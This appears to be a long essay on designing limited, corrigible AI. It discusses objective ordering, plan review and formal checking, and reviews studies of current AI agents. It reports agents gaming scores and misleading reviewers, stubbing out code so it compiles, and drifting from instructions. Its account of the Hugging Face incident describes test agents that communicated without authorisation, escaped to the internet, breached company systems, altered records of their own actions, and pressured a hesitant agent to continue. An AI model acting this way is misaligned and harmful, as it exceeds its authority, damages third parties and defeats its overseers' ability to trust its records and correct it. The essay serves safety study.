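An objective only matters when the agent is choosing between actions that do equally well on every higher-ranked objective. The agent would not lie to its operators even if one lie would get every car on Earth painted. Nayebi proves that an agent that follows these objectives perfectly is corrigible over many steps, even if it can observe only part of its surroundings. If it has learned them imperfectly, the chance of failure grows in proportion to its errors rather than exponentially. He also proves that no such guarantee is possible for an agent that adds safety and performance into one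 unrestricted reward, which is how companies usually train language models.

One reader doubted that a strict order of objectives could work in practice. An agent that is uncertain about the world will almost always find one action very slightly better than another for its top priority, so it would never reach a tie and the task would never influence what it did. Nayebi replied that his first four objectives do not require long-range forecasts. Each tests only the next step, and many actions can pass equally well. Only the fifth, the task, requires looking further ahead. The reader accepted this but thought the hard part remained, which is to build an AI that is short-sighted about the first four objectives and not about the fifth.

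Another reader asked where "don't kill everyone" belonged. Nayebi placed it under the fourth objective, because killing everyone would remove so many chances to correct the agent later, and said designers could move it up to the second. A test that checks one step at a time may still miss harm that builds up, since a thousand steps might each be easy to reverse but hard to reverse together.

Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary, possibly hacked agent will remain safe forever. The question is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible. But inspectors can efficiently check behaviour over a limited number of steps. This favours short runs, since operators could repeat the check for each one.

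### Plans that only people carry out

The operators might feel safer if the AI only wrote its plan down. In a debate with Ngo about this kind of planner, Yudkowsky asked what difference it would make to have a person carry out the plan. If an AI designs a nanomachine, the same DNA reaches the laboratory whether the AI sends the order itself or a person reads it and retypes it into an email.

He argued that the danger comes from the search for a plan, not from the planner's desires. He imagined a faulty time machine that prints whatever instructions will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but following its instructions might kill its operators if killing them would lead to more paperclips. A planner that searches for whatever text will lead to the most pink cars is dangerous for the same reason, since some of the most effective texts might work by misleading the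 reader.

Ngo suggested a planner that solves problems about imaginary situations and has no goals concerning the real world. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system could exist and would be noticeably less dangerous. But he thought training might not produce one, even if developers trained only on imaginary problems. He also thought one line of outer code could turn it into an agent, since anyone could describe the real world to it as if it were imaginary and have another program carry out its plan. If that plan would kill the operators in the imaginary situation, carrying it out might kill the real operators.

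Ngo then proposed limiting the AI to short, general descriptions, which would leave less room for harmful details. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can write a program that prints "go save the world". He argued that a short plan is valuable only if it was hard to find, and that finding it requires the deep understanding that makes the AI dangerous. Ngo also hoped training could produce an AI that spent 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating its readers. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

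Yudkowsky's argument is strong against treating the written plan as safe in itself. It is weaker against an arrangement in which people review the plan and can refuse it. Experts can judge a short plan such as "Use water-based paint and start with parked cars" and fill in the rest themselves. Reviewers become less useful as the plan depends more on things they do not understand.

Review can even concentrate the mistakes where the reviewers are weakest, without the AI intending it. Suppose an AI produces 100 flawed painting plans, half with mechanical flaws and half with chemical ones. The reviewers catch 99 per cent of the mechanical flaws but only 20 per cent of the chemical ones. About 40 flawed plans get through, nearly all with chemical flaws. If the AI then learns from which plans people approve, it will produce more plans of the kind that people misjudge.

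### Work that a machine can check

Some results need no human judgment of this sort. In a formal proof, each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program can check every step. Who wrote the proof and why don't matter, because even a malicious author cannot get an invalid step past a sound checker.

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why science is harder to check than theorem proving. People have to understand a scientific result before they can judge it. The AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world, which a theorem prover can ignore. And it often has to design experiments, which means searching for actions that will have particular effects. A plan for painting cars has all of these features.

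Only part of the AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 had been formally verified. Mathematicians still need to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statements of the verified results mean what they appear to mean. For the other results, they have to read the arguments for errors, much as the operators would have to read a plan. A model can write such arguments far faster than people can referee them, so formal checking becomes more valuable as models improve.

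People still have to check the statement carefully, because if someone defines a term wrongly, the program may verify a valid proof of an uninteresting theorem. A limited AI's operators would face a larger version of this problem, since they would have to state in a formal language what they want from the physical world. The proof oracle avoids the larger problem because it deals only with pure mathematics, which is also why it is not pivotal.

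Engineers could still check parts of the car-painting plan mechanically. They could prove that a robot's control software never opens the paint valve unless its camera system has reported a car, and that it closes the valve within two seconds of an abort signal. They could not prove in the same way that the object in front of the camera is a car, or that the paint is harmless. But if mechanical checks covered 9,000 of a plan's 10,000 steps, the reviewers could spend ten times as long on each of the remaining 1,000.

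## What current AI agents do with bounded tasks

People already use AI agents much as they would use a limited AI, so we can observe whether a bounded order produces bounded behaviour.

Today's agents only partly resemble the proposed tools. Nobody built them to be narrow. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, ran alignment experiments in one of the studies below and wrote machine-learning papers in another. The agents also know a good deal about their situation. In an OpenAI test, some reasoned about how an automatic scorer would judge them, and one wondered whether anyone was recording its thoughts. They can work for days, usually in a series of sessions linked by written notes. They most resemble the proposed tools in that they do not rewrite their own parameters as they work.

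### Agents that correct other models

Alignment research is one candidate for a pivotal task, and researchers have tested agents on its most measurable part. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The target models were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

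Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. In every round, an agent went through these steps:

1. It read a survey of earlier research, its own notes and the other agents' results.
2. It chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. It submitted its code to a monitor, another copy of Claude, which looked for forbidden shortcuts such as training on the test questions.
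4. It trained the target model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

Each round began in a fresh session. The agents stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if their scores levelled off.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved. If $s_0$ is the model's score before training, $s$ is its score afterwards and 1 is a perfect score, the share is

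$$\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests. An agent that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so it could not succeed while neglecting one test.

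For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 alignment researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers had tackled, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent.

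The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that agents in an earlier project also outperformed people, in this case at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

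Chen and colleagues used a second monitor to search the records of 1,601 agent attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation. In ten, it built training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

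An agent that resubmits an unchanged model is pursuing the score, not the honesty it is supposed to measure. The harm here was slight because someone else did the scoring and kept one test hidden. But at the same rate of cheating, a project of 1,000 short runs would contain about 24 attempts to cheat, and its operators would have to catch the ones that mattered. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

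The result also depends on the choice of problem, since people had already defined each failure and written tests for it. A high score on those tests cannot rule out the unnoticed errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would persist after extensive training on other tasks.

In a further experiment, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, had to correct a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. The agent could write training examples but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

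This is a limited form of successor design. Sonnet 5 helped shape a stronger model's behaviour but did not modify itself. People kept the job bounded by choosing the goal, the method and the audit. The experiment did not address whether the agent would have respected those limits if it could have changed them.

### Porting a program that already works

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors that had made Bun unreliable. He thought that translating its 535,496 lines by hand would take a small team a year. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he did it in 11 days with up to 64 Claude agents at a time. He has a conflict of interest, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

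Sumner supervised the agents closely. He first spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At least two other agents reviewed each coding agent's work. They saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and their only job was to find mistakes.

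The agents still misread an order. Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile, meaning that it could be translated into code a computer can run. The agents took this as permission to replace the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Such a program may compile, but it does not do its job. Sumner told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long justification, and the problem stopped a few hours later.

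Sumner could be confident about the finished port because Bun's existing test suite, with a million individual checks, did not depend on the programming language. Two days after the first full round of testing, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner writes that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the port since June and that barely anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was higher than the latest official release, which supports the claim that Claude Code uses the port.

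The port is good evidence that agents can finish a very large bounded job under supervision. However, the old program already defined almost everything the new one should do, and the designers of a brain-uploading device would have no such guide. The port is also a poor test of objective horizons, since gaining resources or influence outside the project would hardly have helped an agent translate a file.

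### Research without a score

Agents do much worse when they have no numerical score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to answer the main questions of two papers that were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for computing. The original authors graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

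The agents, which again used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but were bad at changing course. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, often on weak evidence, and spent the remaining days defending the conclusion that no approach would work. Their own reviewing system never accepted a draft, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

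These agents could replan near the bottom of Lucassen and colleagues' planning stack but hardly ever near the top. Developers might deliberately give a limited AI this weakness to keep it from examining its values, but here it ruined the research. The comparison is loose because giving up a failing method is very different from examining one's values, which Kirgis and colleagues did not study.

The agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one agent never used a paid reviewing service it had been told to use. Kirgis and colleagues call this instruction drift and suspect that the instructions faded when the software compressed the record of a long session. They found no significant attempt to cheat, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But limits on an AI's task are of little use if the AI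 forgets them during a long session.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. Some members of the team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and most of the same failures appeared, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The experiment cannot establish what a stronger model would do.

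### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents given narrow tasks did far more than anyone had asked. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task required an agent to break into a particular program on a test machine and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof of success. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

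OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Later they gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal OpenAI research model was responsible for most of the attack.

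OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, although Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they seemed to be looking for the answers. Most had already obtained a correct flag by cheating. They had read that the scorer would also check how an agent got its flag, so they looked for a way to make their success appear legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. Many agents had already held a passing flag for days, and the attack did not improve their scores.

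The agents behaved much like the broomstick that keeps pouring because it cannot be certain the cauldron is full. They had the one flag they were told to get, but they doubted it would count, so they kept trying despite the limited goal. The investigations do not establish that the agents were calculating expected scores, as the broomstick does.

OpenAI identifies four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident:

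1. Reward hacking. Cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training had reinforced it.
2. Persistence. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents seldom gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.
3. Unauthorised communication. OpenAI believes that this grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together.
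4. Adopting other agents' goals. Agents often trusted requests from agents that had no authority over them.

OpenAI also ran the test without the protections it uses for its public products, and it did not monitor the agents' reasoning. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could make attacks on computer infrastructure 100 or more times less likely. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company failed to act on several earlier signs. One internal team had noticed agents leaving messages in late May.

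#### What the agents knew about their orders

Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their orders. One paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted permission to proceed, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Some agents refused to take part, and others argued against particular tactics.

Thinking about whether the work was right was a safeguard in the agents that refused. A designer who removed that ability to prevent dangerous reflection might also lose the refusals. But the ability did not restrain most of the agents. METR looked at 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent soon joined in.

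The incident also gives little support to the idea that an AI is safe as long as it never examines its values. OpenAI's four explanations involve cheating, persistence and misplaced trust, and none requires an agent to have examined its values. The agents did, however, have self-knowledge that matters for supervision. At least 20 per cent of those METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in altering parts of them. These were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Still, operators who check an AI's work from its records need to know that the AI cannot edit them.

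#### Sacrifices for the group

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. Others acted as recruiters and sought out agents with little of their computing budget left. This counts against a simple picture in which each agent optimises only its own score in its own short episode.

It does not prove that the agents had long-term goals. Some volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to lose. Nearly all the projects METR describes were about passing the same test. The agents may simply have learned to be helpful to whoever asked, including one another. Working in groups may cause problems even when agents have permission to do so. According to a summary of another study by Anthropic, teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective but less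 aligned than those of single agents.

The figure of 700 out of 1,200 does not measure how often agents in general commit crimes, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and METR studied only those that used the message board. The agents had been told to break into software, and many of their tasks were impossible. An AI designing a vaccine offline would have less reason to attack a company's servers and fewer ways to reach them. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, relied on AI systems to read most of the records, and did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

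### Long jobs and shared memory

All of these jobs went on for days, and in each case information survived from one session or agent to the next.

| Job | Duration | What carried information over |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting other models | Up to 48 hours per problem | Each agent's notes and a shared forum |
| Porting Bun | 11 days | The code and written translation rules |
| Writing research papers | Six days | Project files and a research log |
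| ExploitGym, from the new message board to the end of the attack | About five days | A message board that nobody had authorised |

In the first three jobs, people gave the agents memory because the work depended on it. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a project on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap instead of 23.3 per cent. They ran each version only once, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the result suggests that strict forgetting makes agents less effective.

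The ExploitGym agents used a message board as a shared memory. OpenAI's repairs in early July erased one board, but the agents had built another by 8 July. About ten hours after it appeared, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder found it, received a file of the founder's research and went on to direct much of the group's work. Clearing each agent's own memory would not have stopped them from passing on research this way.

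Early on 12 July, a large number of agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack that METR had identified. METR could not determine why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The end of these runs seems to have helped, although METR thinks the agents' failure to learn anything useful about the scorer also contributed.

OpenAI is training models to keep to their original task and permissions throughout long jobs, even if they find new tools or exposed passwords, or other agents try to persuade them otherwise. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. A limited AI would need this ability more than most AIs, because nobody can be sure in advance that a pivotal task is possible. If its operators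 ask for a brain scanner that cannot be built with the equipment they have, the AI has to be able to tell them so and stop.
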